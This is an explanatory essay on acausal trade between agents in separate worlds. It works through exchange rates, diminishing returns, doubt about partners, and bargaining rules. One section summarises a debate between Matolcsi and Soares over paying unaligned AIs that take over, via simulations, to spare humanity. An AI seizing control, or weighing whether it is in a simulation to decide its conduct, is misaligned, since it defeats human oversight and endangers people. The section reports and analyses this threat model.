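Start from the selfish outcome, where Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16, and suppose they make two changes:

- Bob moves one unit to Alice's goals. He has four left for himself, worth √8 or 2.83, so he loses 0.33. Alice gains 1.
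- Alice moves half a unit to Bob's goals. She has spent nothing on him so far, so this first half unit gives him √1 = 1. She loses 0.5.

Alice ends at 10.5 and Bob at 3.83. Together they now spend 4.5 units on Bob's goals instead of 5, but he is better off because those units are spread over two universes.

If they repeat the swap, Bob loses 0.38 and gains 0.41, which puts him at 3.86 and Alice at 11. A third swap on the same terms would hurt him, since he would lose 0.45 and gain only 0.32. But if Alice instead gives a whole unit in return for his next unit, she stays at 11 and he rises to 4. They are then spending two units on Bob in each universe, and no further change can help one of them without hurting the other.

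### Exchange rates

The rate at which Alice loses utility as Bob gains it shows most clearly why they have to stop there. Once a universe has produced x units of utility for Bob, a small further gain for Bob takes x times as much utility from Alice, which is the slope of the x²/2 loss given earlier. In the selfish outcome, this rate is 0 in Alice's universe and 3.16 in Bob's.

Both people can gain whenever the rate at which Alice's gains trade off against Bob's differs between their universes. Suppose one more unit for Bob means one less for Alice in her universe, but three less for her in his. If Alice produces 0.02 more for Bob, she loses about 0.02. If Bob produces 0.01 less for himself, he can produce about 0.03 more for Alice. Each of them ends up about 0.01 better off. Economists call this rate the marginal rate of substitution, and Treutlein applies the standard result that an outcome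 is off the Pareto frontier if the rates differ, unless someone has already gone as far as they can in the direction that would help.

The exchange rate between Alice's value and Bob's is the same in both universes when they spend the same amount on Bob in each. If that amount is s, Alice gets 15 − 2s and Bob gets 2√(2s). Alice does better than her selfish 10 if s is below 2.5, and Bob does better than his selfish 3.16 if s is above 1.25. They still have to choose among the efficient deals both would accept, which range from one where Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing to one where Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing.

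Alice and Bob cannot confer, but they don't have to plan these swaps together. Each can maximise Alice's utility plus w times Bob's, which means spending on Bob until a little more utility for him would take w times as much from Alice. If both use w = 2, they spend two units on Bob in each universe, and Alice ends up with 11 and Bob with 4. If Alice uses 1 and Bob uses 3, she spends half a unit on him and he spends 4.5 on himself. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets only 10, so the mismatch wastes one unit.

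Treutlein proves this for any number of agents whose utilities are additive across worlds. If they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with every weight positive, they reach the frontier. If they use different weights and the limits of what each can produce are smooth curves, they miss it. Where the curves have kinks, agents with slightly different weights may still reach it. A weight of 2 has meaning only on the utility scales chosen here, so the agents still need a way to agree on a weight.

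### Why the first bit of help is cheap

Alice's starting price of zero is an example of a general effect. Hanson (2012) points out in *Marginal charity* that the choice that is best for you is usually not best for everyone else. Just as the ground is almost level near the top of a smooth hill, a small step away from your own optimum makes you only slightly worse off, while the benefit to other people may still be rising in that direction.

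*Marginal charity for other people* (Trammell 2019) states the condition more exactly. Your own interest must be smooth at its maximum, and the benefit to others must not be flat there. Suppose that moving a distance x from your optimum loses you a·x² and brings others b·x. They gain b/(a·x) for each unit you lose, and this ratio grows without limit as x shrinks. The total benefit shrinks too. A property developer who adds one floor beyond the most profitable height may do some good for very little lost profit, but the good is limited to what one floor provides.

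Trammell also applies the idea to getting other people to make such small changes. *Marginal charity*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, gives the example of paying demographers to extend their projections slightly further into the future. Acausal trade is similar, but instead of paying Bob, Alice makes a small sacrifice of her own and relies on the decision link for Bob to make his.

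Bob stops spending on himself only because he has run out of resources, and he would spend a sixth unit on himself if he had one. He therefore loses about 0.32 per unit when he helps Alice, even at the start. Treutlein's general remark that the first help involves no loss assumes smooth frontiers, and in the Alice and Bob example it is true only of Alice. They can still trade, because trade requires only that their two trade-off rates differ.

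### Returns within a world and returns in the total

It is easy to conclude that diminishing returns always make room for trade, but it matters what they diminish in. Bob's square root applies to each universe separately. Suppose instead that it applied to the total spent on him everywhere, so that his utility was

√(2(15 − A − B))

He still gets √10 in the selfish outcome, and his returns still diminish just as steeply. But a unit from Alice now benefits him exactly as much as one of his own. If T is the total spent on Bob, he gets √(2T) and Alice gets 15 − T. Any change in T helps one of them and hurts the other, so the selfish outcome is already on the frontier. The first swap above, in which he gives one unit and she gives half, would cut T to 4.5, lowering his utility to 3 and raising Alice's to 10.5.

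Which version of diminishing returns applies depends on the goal. If Bob wants to relieve suffering wherever it occurs, each universe has its own easy opportunities, so his returns diminish separately in each. If he wants a great theorem proved somewhere, a proof in Alice's universe makes a second one in his own less important to him, so his returns diminish with the total across universes.

Evidence of diminishing returns is easy to find, but much of it concerns local goals, such as a person's own comfort, which nobody in another universe can add to. For example, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites findings that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and that rich countries are often past the point where using more resources helps much. It argues that this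 makes cooperation easier, since people can trade away what would bring them little.

The findings apply to an altruist who wants to improve the lives of people who already exist in each world, because the first resources can go to the poorest. They apply less well to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. If a second city takes the same resources to build as the first and houses as many people, that person's returns may be close to linear until good sites run out.

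Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, so, like returns that diminish in the total, it is not additive across worlds. Suppose Bob could create a million people with a well-being of 6. That raises the overall average if the average elsewhere is 5 and lowers it if the average elsewhere is 7, so Alice can't value his action without knowing about every other world. If actions don't change how many people there are, the average is the total divided by a constant, and an average utilitarian can trade like anyone else. Someone who wants equality between worlds, or who values variety and gives no credit for duplicates, also can't value an action without knowing about other worlds.

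Non-additive agents can still be good trading partners. If Alice's universe could produce what Bob wants with fewer resources than his own, he could gain from a swap even if each extra unit matters less to him as the total across universes grows. But the simple procedure of comparing the resources each good requires, one world at a time, no longer works.

### Insurance

Diminishing returns are also the reason people buy insurance, and the arithmetic looks much like an argument for trade. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Bob or a rival gets all the resources in a world. On a scale where everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, square-root utility makes a certain half share worth √0.5, or 0.71. An even chance of everything is worth only 0.50. Before the toss, both would gladly agree that the winner will share equally. (With linear utility, the half share and the even chance are both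 worth 0.50, and the agreement is pointless.)

But once Bob has won the toss, he has 1, and sharing would reduce that to 0.71. If there is only one world and he chooses by what he now knows, the earlier calculation gives him no reason to share.

Bob might still have a reason to share if there is another world in which the toss went the other way, and he cares about what happens there. Sharing in both worlds then gives him √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, compared with √1 + √0 = 1 if both winners keep everything. This is ordinary acausal trade between two winners with different goals, and it depends on a decision link between them. It also requires returns to diminish within each world. If Bob's returns diminished only in the total across worlds, he would get √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 by sharing and √(1 + 0) = 1 otherwise, so he would gain nothing from the trade.

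Alternatively, Bob might choose as though he didn't yet know the result of the coin toss, as updateless decision theory recommends. He would then share even if the world in which he lost never existed. Armstrong's model excludes deals of this kind. So anyone who uses the 0.71 to argue for a deal has to say whether Bob shares because he cares about the world in which he lost, or because he chooses as though he didn't know the result.

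### Gains from other sources

Exchange rates can also differ because the two universes are suited to different things, even if Bob's returns don't diminish at all. Suppose a unit of resource in Alice's universe produces either 1 for her or 3 for him, while a unit in Bob's produces 0.5 for either of them. Alice's universe is better at both, yet they can still trade. If Bob moves four units to her goals, he loses 2 and she gains 2. If she moves one unit to his, she loses 1 and he gains 3. After both moves, each is 1 better off.

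Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on how much of one agent's utility has to be given up for the other's in each universe. One unit of Alice's utility trades for 3 of Bob's in her universe and for 1 in his. Because these rates are constant, the gains continue until one of them runs out of resources. In every efficient deal that leaves both better off, Bob spends all five of his units on Alice, and she spends between 0.83 and 2.5 of hers on him.

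The two sources often occur together. In Oesterheld's example of suffering and art, each agent has little left to do at home for their own goal. More of a good is worth less where there is already a lot of it, or takes more effort to produce where the easy work is done, so the different starting points give each world an advantage in advancing the other agent's goal.

Trade is easier still when goals barely compete for resources. Suppose Alice wants hospitals and Bob wants beautiful buildings. Hiring a good architect may add little to the cost of a hospital Alice would build anyway, and if Bob is already planning a beautiful building, he could make it a hospital. At the other extreme, if Bob wants less of exactly what Alice wants more of, any gain to one is a loss to the other. When goals are only partly opposed, a partner may help most by refraining from something.

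### Where there is little to gain

If two people have linear utilities and their worlds are equally productive for both goals, the exchange rates are the same everywhere and a swap achieves nothing. Treutlein uses a case like this to show that a pointless deal can even do harm. Suppose each person has one unit. Both end with 1 if they give equal amounts, whether that is nothing, half or everything. But if one gives everything while the other gives half, the first ends with 0.5 and the second with 1.5. Every combination is on the frontier, but the first person would have done better without the deal. Treutlein thinks exact equality is very unlikely in practice. Even near equality, though, makes the possible gains very small.

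Purely local concerns rule out trade, as with the ice cream lover mentioned earlier, and partly local concerns make it less attractive. Suppose Alice and Bob each give half weight to events in the other's universe. In the first swap, Alice still gives up 0.5 but values Bob's unit at only 0.5, so she breaks even. Bob still gains, because he gives up 0.33 and values her help at 0.5. A smaller contribution from Alice would leave both better off, but their gains would be much smaller than before the discount. Doubting whether the partner exists has a similar effect.

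Finally, there may be very little to gain even when the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper. Treutlein illustrates this with frontiers that curve sharply at the selfish point, so that the efficient deals are all very close to it. Suppose two agents are in mirror-image positions, and each can give the other x units of utility but loses k·x²/2 by doing so. The best symmetric deal is for each to give 1/k, which leaves each with a net gain of 1/(2k). That is half a unit if k is 1, but only 0.005 if k is 100, because once each agent has given 0.01 units, any further help takes more from the giver than it adds for the recipient. Hanson's argument therefore shows that a small gain is probably available, but not whether it is worth the trouble of working out what a stranger wants.

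### When the share hardly matters

The size of the gains depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose there are two worlds, each with one agent and a billion units of resources. Both agents care equally about the two worlds, and each values spending on its own goals in the same way as the other. In the selfish outcome, each agent gets all of its own world and none of the other. The table compares this with deals in which an agent gets the same share of both worlds. The square-root column sets the value of one whole world at 1. The logarithmic column adds the natural logarithms of the amounts spent in each world, counting any amount below one unit as worth zero.

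| Agent's outcome | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| All of its own world, none of the other | 1.00 | 20.7 |
| 50% of both worlds | 1.41 | 40.1 |
| 90% of both worlds | 1.90 | 41.2 |
| 10% of both worlds | 0.63 | 36.8 |

If utility grows with the square root of resources, equal sharing raises each agent's utility by 41%, but an agent needs at least a quarter of both worlds to break even, so a tenth is worse than no deal. If utility grows logarithmically, equal sharing raises it by 93%, and even an agent with only a tenth gains 78%, so reaching a deal matters much more than getting a good share. In Treutlein's models, gains under logarithmic returns also hold up better as the agents become less confident about each other.

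These percentages depend heavily on the size of the worlds relative to the amount assigned zero utility. With a hundred units in each world instead of a billion, equal sharing raises logarithmic utility by only 70%, and an agent with a tenth of both worlds just breaks even.

Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from the technology researcher Eric Drexler. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler asks what would happen to competition over resources if the total grew a thousandfold, which he expects advanced AI to make possible. He uses "Paretotopian" for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. His parties live in one world and can talk or fight, so their deal is not acausal, but the reasoning about shares also applies to acausal trade.

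Suppose two parties with logarithmic utility each start with half of the resources. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that gets half of it gains ln 1000, or 6.9. A party that gets 90% gains 7.5, and the other still gains 5.3. Settling for half is better if demanding 90% raises the risk of losing the whole deal by more than about 8 percentage points. If the total grows by only 50%, getting half of it is a gain of 0.41 and getting 90% is a gain of 0.99, while the party left with 10% loses 1.20. Demanding 90% would then be worth a risk of up to 59%, if failure just meant that both kept what they had. Drexler thinks failure could be much worse than that, because grabbing provokes conflict.

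Under logarithmic utility, the extra gain from taking 90% rather than half is the same 0.59 in both cases. Expansion makes the deal too valuable to risk for that extra gain, but once the expansion is certain, the parties have just as much reason to quarrel over shares as before.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later article by Drexler with the same title, accepts a related limit. The argument requires the parties to face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. If they take it in small steps, each step looks more like the 50% case. The article also admits that logarithmic utility doesn't describe people very well. It treats doubling an income of $100,000 as equal to doubling one of $100 million, but most people would care far more about the first. To someone with a modest income, the difference between two enormous shares may matter even less than the logarithm implies.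 It also helps that some desires can be fully satisfied and that several people can use the same information at once. Abundance does less to reduce the desire for higher status than others, or for power over them.

The division still matters for Alice and Bob. Alice's utility is linear, so each extra unit is worth as much to her as the last. Across the efficient deals that both would accept, her gain ranges from 0 to 2.5, so she has good reason to care which deal they reach.

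## Discounting for partners who may not exist

In the swaps so far, Bob exists and wants what Alice thinks he wants. In practice, Alice would have to guess both, and she would never learn whether she was right.

In one of the efficient deals from the range above, Alice moves 1.85 of her ten units to Bob's goals and Bob moves 3.15 of his five to hers, so each universe spends 1.85 on Bob's goals. If both do their part, Alice ends at 11.3 and Bob at 3.85. If Bob doesn't exist, Alice ends at 8.15.

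Alice gives up 1.85 for certain and receives 3.15 only if Bob exists and does his part. She should go ahead if her credence in this (the probability she assigns to it) is above 1.85/3.15, or 0.59. Bob gives up 1.24 on his own scale and receives 1.92, so he needs a credence above 0.64.

These are the same loss-to-gain ratios that earlier determined how strong the decision link had to be, but the credence now has to cover several doubts at once. Alice multiplies the chance that Bob exists, the chance that he then has the values and resources she supposes, and how much her taking part raises the chance that such a person takes part. If she puts these at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the product is 0.576 and she should decline, even though each number is high by itself. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.84 for her to accept.

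In the smaller swap from the last section, Alice gives half a unit and Bob gives one. Alice needs a credence of only 0.50 to break even, and Bob needs only 0.33. At a credence of 0.576, both still expect a small gain. Bob should prefer this swap to the larger one unless he is at least 98% confident in Alice, because the extra units he would give up are worth nearly as much to him as the extra help he would receive.

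Some swap remains worthwhile at any credence above zero because Alice's first bit of help is so valuable to Bob, but the swap quickly becomes tiny as credence falls. If both have a credence of 0.1, Alice will give at most a tenth of what Bob gives, and Bob then gains only if he gives less than 0.02 units. Alice can then expect to gain at most 0.0005 units, which would hardly be worth the effort of thinking about Bob.

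### The double decrease

Armstrong found that doubt reduces trade twice, which he calls the double decrease. In his example, the mirror-image exchange from the last section, an agent loses x²/2 by giving the other x. If both certainly exist, each gives 1 and ends up 1/2 better off.

Suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. Each extra unit of help then brings back only q units in expectation, so each agent keeps helping until its own loss per extra unit reaches q. Each gives q units, loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, so its expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

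Halving q cuts the expected gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and, having the same doubts, gives half as much. At a credence of 0.1, the expected gain is 0.005, compared with 0.5 when the partner is certain to exist. If both agents ignored their doubts and gave the full amount, each would expect a gain of q − 1/2, which is smaller still and becomes a loss when q is below 1/2.

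In larger groups, being unsure that partners exist has a different effect from simply having fewer partners. Suppose every agent is known to exist, and nobody can help two others more efficiently together than separately. Each pair then trades separately, and an agent with n partners gains n/2. Losing a partner reduces that gain by 1/2 and doesn't affect the other trades. Armstrong expects a double decrease in a known, smaller group only if there are synergies among three or more utilities, so that one act can serve several partners more efficiently than separate acts would.

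In an extreme case of synergy, an agent can raise every partner's utility by x while losing only x²/2 in total. With n partners, each agent raises every partner's utility by n, loses n²/2 and receives n², for a net gain of n²/2. Going from two partners to one now cuts the gain from 2 to 1/2. Real synergies would be weaker. For example, a third person might build a beautiful hospital that serves both a partner who wants hospitals and one who wants beauty.

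### Many worlds and many types

Someone who relies on a very large universe has a different calculation to make, because she has many possible partners and probably many near-copies of herself. Treutlein sorts the players into types, where a type covers both what a player values and what she is able to do. Each of n players lives in her own world. If utilities are additive across worlds and players of the same type act alike, the expected utility of a player of type t is

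EU(t) = u(t → t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′ → t)

Here u(t′ → t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability a player of type t assigns to any given other player having type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t.

The first term is what she does for herself in her own world, and it stays the same size however many worlds there are. The rest grows in proportion to n − 1, so with enough worlds her own becomes negligible. Her decision still matters because, as in the earlier game with two types, the other players of her type decide as she does. A deal is therefore good for her when the gains from other types, weighted by how common she thinks those types are, exceed the loss from her own type, weighted in the same way. (The inequality in the summary of Treutlein's study has the signs on one side reversed, but a later corollary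 gives it correctly.)

Alice and Bob can stand for two types of agent. If every Alice gives 1.85 and every Bob gives 3.15, the deal is good for the Alices when Bobs make up more than 37% of the combined group, and good for the Bobs when Alices make up more than 39%. So if everyone agrees on the proportions, the deal is good for both types when between 37% and 61% of the group are Bobs.

Worlds without participants don't affect these figures. Suppose only one world in a billion contains an Alice or a Bob who would take part, with equal numbers of each. An Alice then gains an average of 0.65 from each of the other participants, so three of them make up for the 1.85 she gives up in her own world. A Bob needs four, so four billion worlds would be enough. Alice has to estimate how common her partners are compared with people like herself.

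Doubts about reciprocation can be discounted for in the same way. If all the Alices take part but only half the Bobs do, each Bob counts for half, and Bobs must make up 54% of the two groups for the deal to benefit the Alices. If half of each type take part, the threshold stays at 37%.

This result differs from the double decrease because the two calculations treat the agent's own sacrifice differently. In Armstrong's example, the sacrifice is certain and only the partner's existence is in doubt. With many worlds, a doubt that applies equally to every type reduces the losses as well as the gains. The double decrease returns when an agent thinks most of the other players are of her own type.

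### How fast the gains shrink

Treutlein works this out for two equally common types with the same resources and the same returns. Let c be each type's credence that another player is of the other type. When c is 0.5, players learn nothing about others from their own type. When c is zero, each type thinks that everyone else shares its values and that there is nobody to trade with. The table gives the best symmetric deal for three values of c. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resource in each world. Gains are percentages of what each type expects from the selfish outcome.

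| Credence in the other type | Square root: share given away | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share given away | Logarithm: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, each player gives away a share of c²/(c² + (1 − c)²), which falls roughly with the square of the credence c. The gain, √(c² + (1 − c)²)/(1 − c) − 1, falls at least as fast. With logarithmic returns, the best share to give away is c, and the gain falls roughly in proportion to c, because even a tenth of a billion units is worth most of what the whole billion is worth.

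Anyone checking these figures against Treutlein's examples will find two apparent misprints. In the square-root example, the formula for the gain uses r, which later stands for resources, where it should use the credence in one's own type. In the logarithmic example, he gives the condition for trade as p ≤ 1/r, where p is the credence in one's own type. Since p is at least a half in this example, that condition would rule out every deal he goes on to plot. His formula allows trade whenever the credence in the other type is above 1/r, which is one in a billion here.

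Logarithmic returns also make mistakes about the credence less serious. Suppose both types split everything equally when c is really 0.1. With square-root returns, each ends up 21% worse off than without a deal, but with logarithmic returns each still gains about 7%, close to the 9% from the best deal.

### Unusual agents and closed doors

Armstrong began his series on acausal trade expecting subtle theoretical problems and concluded that most of the issues were practical. Agents might all be so unusual that nobody could work out which ones exist. Their goals might be hard to combine, and their ways of deciding or their ideas of fairness might be incompatible. Designers might also build agents that refuse to trade acausally. He weighs these problems against the possibly enormous number of potential agents. He thinks trade probably needs such numbers to make up for the guesswork, since an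 agent can only imagine its partners.

Having rare goals limits an agent's gains from trade less than having goals nobody knows about. In one of Treutlein's examples, with square-root returns, everyone agrees that three quarters of players are of one type and a quarter of the other. Under the rule he uses to divide the gains, the common type ends up about 23% better off than in the selfish outcome and the rare type about 55% better off. All players spend about 15% of their resources on the rare type's goals, and the rare type gains because players in so many worlds now do a little for it. This works only because everybody knows that the rare type exists and what it wants. An agent whose goals no stranger would think of can still help others, but has no reason to expect help in return.

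Having more agents may not solve this. Treutlein points out that if there are as many types as players, the expected number of players of any given type may stay roughly constant however large n becomes. Alice's own world is then no longer negligible in the calculation, and her position may be more like that of someone with a few doubtful partners. It would help her to have many agents with each kind of goal, but a larger universe provides that only if the number of kinds of goals grows more slowly than the number of agents.

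Armstrong also suggested a patch that seems to stop a particular agent from trading acausally. He had vaguely assumed that all agents might turn themselves into acausal traders, but the patch means they need not. The remaining traders should therefore expect fewer partners and offer less, knowing their partners expect the same. He wondered, half-jokingly, whether he had just put massive tariffs on the whole network. One reply was that there isn't much trade to disrupt yet, and that a better understanding of what others might do could increase it.

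In a large universe, though, such a patch would work like any other doubt about reciprocation. It would do little harm if it were equally common in every type, and more harm if it were more common among potential partners than among one's own type.

### When beliefs have no common source

Treutlein assumes that all players start from the same probability distribution over types, a common prior, and that their beliefs differ only because each then learns her own type. Two randomly chosen players are therefore as likely to be an Alice and then a Bob as a Bob and then an Alice. So if the two types are equally common and an Alice gives a 40% chance to another player being a Bob, a Bob must give a 40% chance to another player being an Alice. This lets an Alice work out a Bob's belief from her own. Since 40% is above both the Alices' threshold of 37% and the Bobs' threshold of 39%, she can conclude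 that the large swap suits both types.

Without a common prior, she can't draw this conclusion. The Bobs might have different beliefs about the universe and put the share of Alices at 30%. They would then refuse the swap, while the Alices, reasoning from their own 40%, would give 1.85 each and get nothing. To avoid this, an Alice would need separate estimates of what Bobs believe and of what Bobs think Alices believe. Treutlein's rule for dividing gains would also lose its basis, because it weights each type by its probability under the shared prior.

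He says that relaxing the assumption of a shared prior could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. The assumption is convenient but not obviously true. The model can handle two civilisations that disagree because they have different evidence, but nothing guarantees that they began with the same prior. Armstrong lists how agents could share a prior among his difficulties with deals made before anyone exists.

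Infinite worlds, which Treutlein's model sets aside, cause a different problem for the formula. He considers an infinite universe the most likely case in which there would be enough agents for ECL. With infinitely many Bobs, the total spent on Alice's goals may be infinite with or without a deal, in which case the formula can't be used to choose between them. Comparing averages per world doesn't solve this. Only proportions matter when n is large, but infinite collections don't have fixed proportions. Infinitely many Alices and Bobs can be listed alternately, so that half of any long stretch are Bobs, or with nine Alices to each Bob, so that a tenth are. The large swap suits both types under the first listing but not the second. Some writers therefore give each situation a weight, or measure, instead of counting cases. An Alice then has to defend her choice of weights and expect the Bobs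 to choose similar ones.

### Paying AI systems in other worlds

These discounts are central to a dispute about one proposed deal. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 post by David Matolcsi, considers worlds where people keep control of the AI systems they build and worlds where an AI with its own goals takes over and might kill everyone. Matolcsi proposes that people who keep control use some of their resources to simulate societies on the verge of building such an AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation but leaves the humans unharmed, and binds itself to keep doing so before it is capable enough to test whether its world is real, the people running the simulation give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it may do best to leave its own Earth alone.

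Matolcsi regards this as basically acausal trade. The AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is one of these simulations. If its utility is linear in planets, it should accept if it thinks the probability that it is in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. Humans gain because of diminishing returns. He admits that a total utilitarian, who values each extra planet full of happy lives as much as the last, should reject a deal that gives up ten planets to save one. He would accept the deal anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

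Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued earlier that decision theory would not rescue people in this way. One of his objections is that the human partners in such a trade may not exist. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping control should not infer that people keep control in 20% of the worlds that branch off from the present one. Perhaps they keep it in nearly all of them or in nearly none, and we don't know which. In that case, an AI that has taken over has strong evidence that people keep control in nearly none. In Treutlein's terms, the players' types are positively correlated, which reduces the gains from trade and eliminates them if everyone always has the same type.

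In an example from Soares, success requires 75 even-odds quantum events to all go the right way, so the surviving worlds make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total. Even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they would struggle to get a single star for the people in the other worlds, assuming the AI values each additional unit of matter equally.

Matolcsi replied that the payers need not come from worlds that split off from ours recently, since any sufficiently similar civilisation might adopt the scheme. He and another commenter also argued that the outcome can't be so firmly fixed, because quantum events decades ago affected who was born. If one able researcher's existence changes the odds of survival by even one in ten billion, the share of worlds that survive must be far larger than Soares's figure. Soares agreed that 75 quantum events could very likely change the outcome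 if they were spread over fifty years. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 starting from today, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

He also pointed out a trade-off in who would help us. People in worlds that split off recently would care most about us, but most of those worlds share our fate. More of the worlds that split off long ago survive, but their survivors have many more lost populations to help.

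The survivors must also know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't observe which. Matolcsi suggests they could simulate how such systems arise and pay a representative sample. If one system in a hundred wants obelisks, about a hundredth of the payments go to obelisk-lovers, but those payments have to persuade only a hundredth of the systems. The number of possible goals therefore cancels out, as participation rates do in the many-worlds formula.

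Soares at first objected that survivors could sample only from plausible civilisations, and that there might be so many more of these than real ones that the payments would be spread too thinly to matter. Matolcsi proposed a bet, to be settled by a panel of judges, and while the two were working out its terms Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. At least one later commenter thought the concession was a mistake.

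Other commenters doubted that the survivors would hand over the promised planets, since nobody today can bind people in the far future. Matolcsi also worries that, once he and his friends are safe, he might decide the planets have better uses. If the reward is large, the deal can still be worthwhile for the AI despite some of this doubt. If only half of those running the simulations would keep the bargain, the AI's threshold rises from 9% to 17%.

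The AI could need much more than a planet in return for sparing people, though. If sparing them delayed its expansion by a year, some galaxies would become permanently unreachable. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi puts this loss at one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are expanding too. He thinks enough people would contribute to make up for it, but that depends on the share of worlds in which people survive. If they survived in one world in a billion, compensating the AI would take a fifth of everything the survivors own at the lower estimate, and ten times everything they own at the higher one. Matolcsi accepts that the trade becomes difficult at such odds if it has to make up for a year's delay.

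The simulations may not be necessary. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses would consider only how much the survivors offer and how large a share of reality they control, so running more simulations would not improve the offer. Matolcsi agreed about AI systems that reason like ideal acausal traders, but thought the first AI to take over might reason differently. In that case, a high chance of being in a simulation might sway it.

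Despite his concession, Soares is still not persuaded by the proposal as a whole. He thinks it amounts to an AI selling people, or records of them, to aliens it meets, and that few of the bidders would be friendly to people. Some buyers might act out of reciprocity, and he now accepts that their share is not vanishingly small. But he expects many would buy people for reasons of their own, so what happened to those people would more likely be strange than good.

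## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Suppose Alice no longer doubts that Bob exists, that he wants what she thinks he wants, and that he will take part if she does. She still has to decide how much to give him. In the efficient deals that benefit them both, each universe spends the same amount, x, on Bob's goals, where x is between 1.25 and 2.5 units. Compared with the selfish outcome, Alice gains 5 − 2x and Bob gains 2√(2x) − √10, so she prefers a smaller x and he prefers a larger one. If they could talk, they could bargain over x. Because they can't, each has to pick x alone, and the deal works as intended only if they pick the same number.

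Economists call this the bargaining problem, and the mathematician John Nash gave it its standard form in 1950. He described a negotiation using only the set of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement and the disagreement point. A bargaining rule, or solution, picks one outcome for every problem of this kind. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two uses for such a rule, predicting what negotiators will do and advising them as an arbitrator would. Alice needs a rule for both purposes. She wants to predict what Bob will choose, but he is also trying to predict her choice, so her best guide is a rule supported by good reasons that he could find too.

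Everything below takes the selfish outcome, 10 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob, as the disagreement point. Other defaults would give other answers.

Nash's set-up also assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who toss a coin to choose between the park and the cinema. Alice and Bob can't watch the same coin, but if their utilities are additive across worlds, two separate tosses give them the same expected utilities as a shared one. A lottery wouldn't help them anyway, because Bob has diminishing returns.

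### Four requirements

Most of the literature starts from a few properties, called axioms, that a good rule should have. Treutlein lists four that he finds plausible for agents who can't communicate:

- Nobody loses. Each party does at least as well as with no deal.
- Nothing is wasted. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Rescaling changes nothing. If someone restates Bob's utility in different units, the rule still picks the same deal.
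- Names don't matter. If the parties swap positions, they swap results, so two parties in identical positions get the same.

The simplest rule is to maximise the sum of the two utilities. With these numbers, the sum is largest at x = 0.5, where Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2. The total is 16, compared with 13.16 in the selfish outcome, but Bob is 1.16 worse off because he gives away 4.5 of his five units and receives only half a unit in return. The result also depends on the scale used to measure each utility. If Bob's utilities were all a hundred times larger, the sum would be largest when both universes spent everything on Bob.

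In his model of separate rooms, Armstrong adopted the convention that a fair deal raises both parties' numbers by the same amount. Here that means x = 2.05, which gives each party a gain of 0.89 and wastes nothing. Under this rule, making more deals possible never leaves either party worse off. But the rule fails the rescaling requirement. If Bob's numbers are multiplied by 100, it gives x = 1.27, so Alice gains 2.46 out of a possible 2.5 and Bob gains almost nothing.

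Two well-known rules satisfy all four requirements. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, here

(5 − 2x) × (2√(2x) − √10)

The product is largest at x ≈ 1.846, which is the deal from the last section, where Alice gives 1.85 units and Bob gives 3.15. At that point, a small change in x raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. These percentages don't depend on the units used to measure each gain, so rescaling makes no difference.

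The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the outcome on the frontier that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain they could get without harming the other. That largest gain is 2.5 for Alice and 1.31 for Bob. The rule picks x ≈ 1.848, where each gets 52% of their maximum.

| Rule | x | Alice | Her gain | Bob | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.85 | 11.31 | 1.31 | 3.84 | 0.68 |
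| Kalai-Smorodinsky, largest gains from deals that harm nobody | 1.85 | 11.30 | 1.30 | 3.85 | 0.68 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, largest gains from any outcome | 2.02 | 10.96 | 0.96 | 4.02 | 0.86 |
| Equal gains | 2.05 | 10.89 | 0.89 | 4.05 | 0.89 |
| Largest sum | 0.50 | 14.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | −1.16 |

The first two rows agree to within 0.01, but that is an accident of this example.

### The argument for the product

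Maximising a product looks arbitrary until one sees what leads to it. Nash added one more requirement to efficiency, symmetry and rescaling. Suppose the parties would choose a certain deal, and then learn that some of the other deals were never possible. If the deal they chose is still available, they should stick with it. Nash's followers usually call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that only the product rule meets all these requirements, and the proof that Kıbrıs gives for two parties is short:

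1. Rescale both utilities so that no deal counts as 0 for each party and the Nash outcome counts as 1 for each. For Alice and Bob, this means measuring her gains in units of 1.31 and his in units of 0.68.
2. On these scales, no possible deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step towards it from the Nash outcome would raise the product above 1, and the Nash outcome already has the highest product.
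3. Now imagine a larger problem in which the parties can have any gains that add up to 2 or less. Their positions in it are identical, so an efficient and symmetric rule has to give each of them 1.
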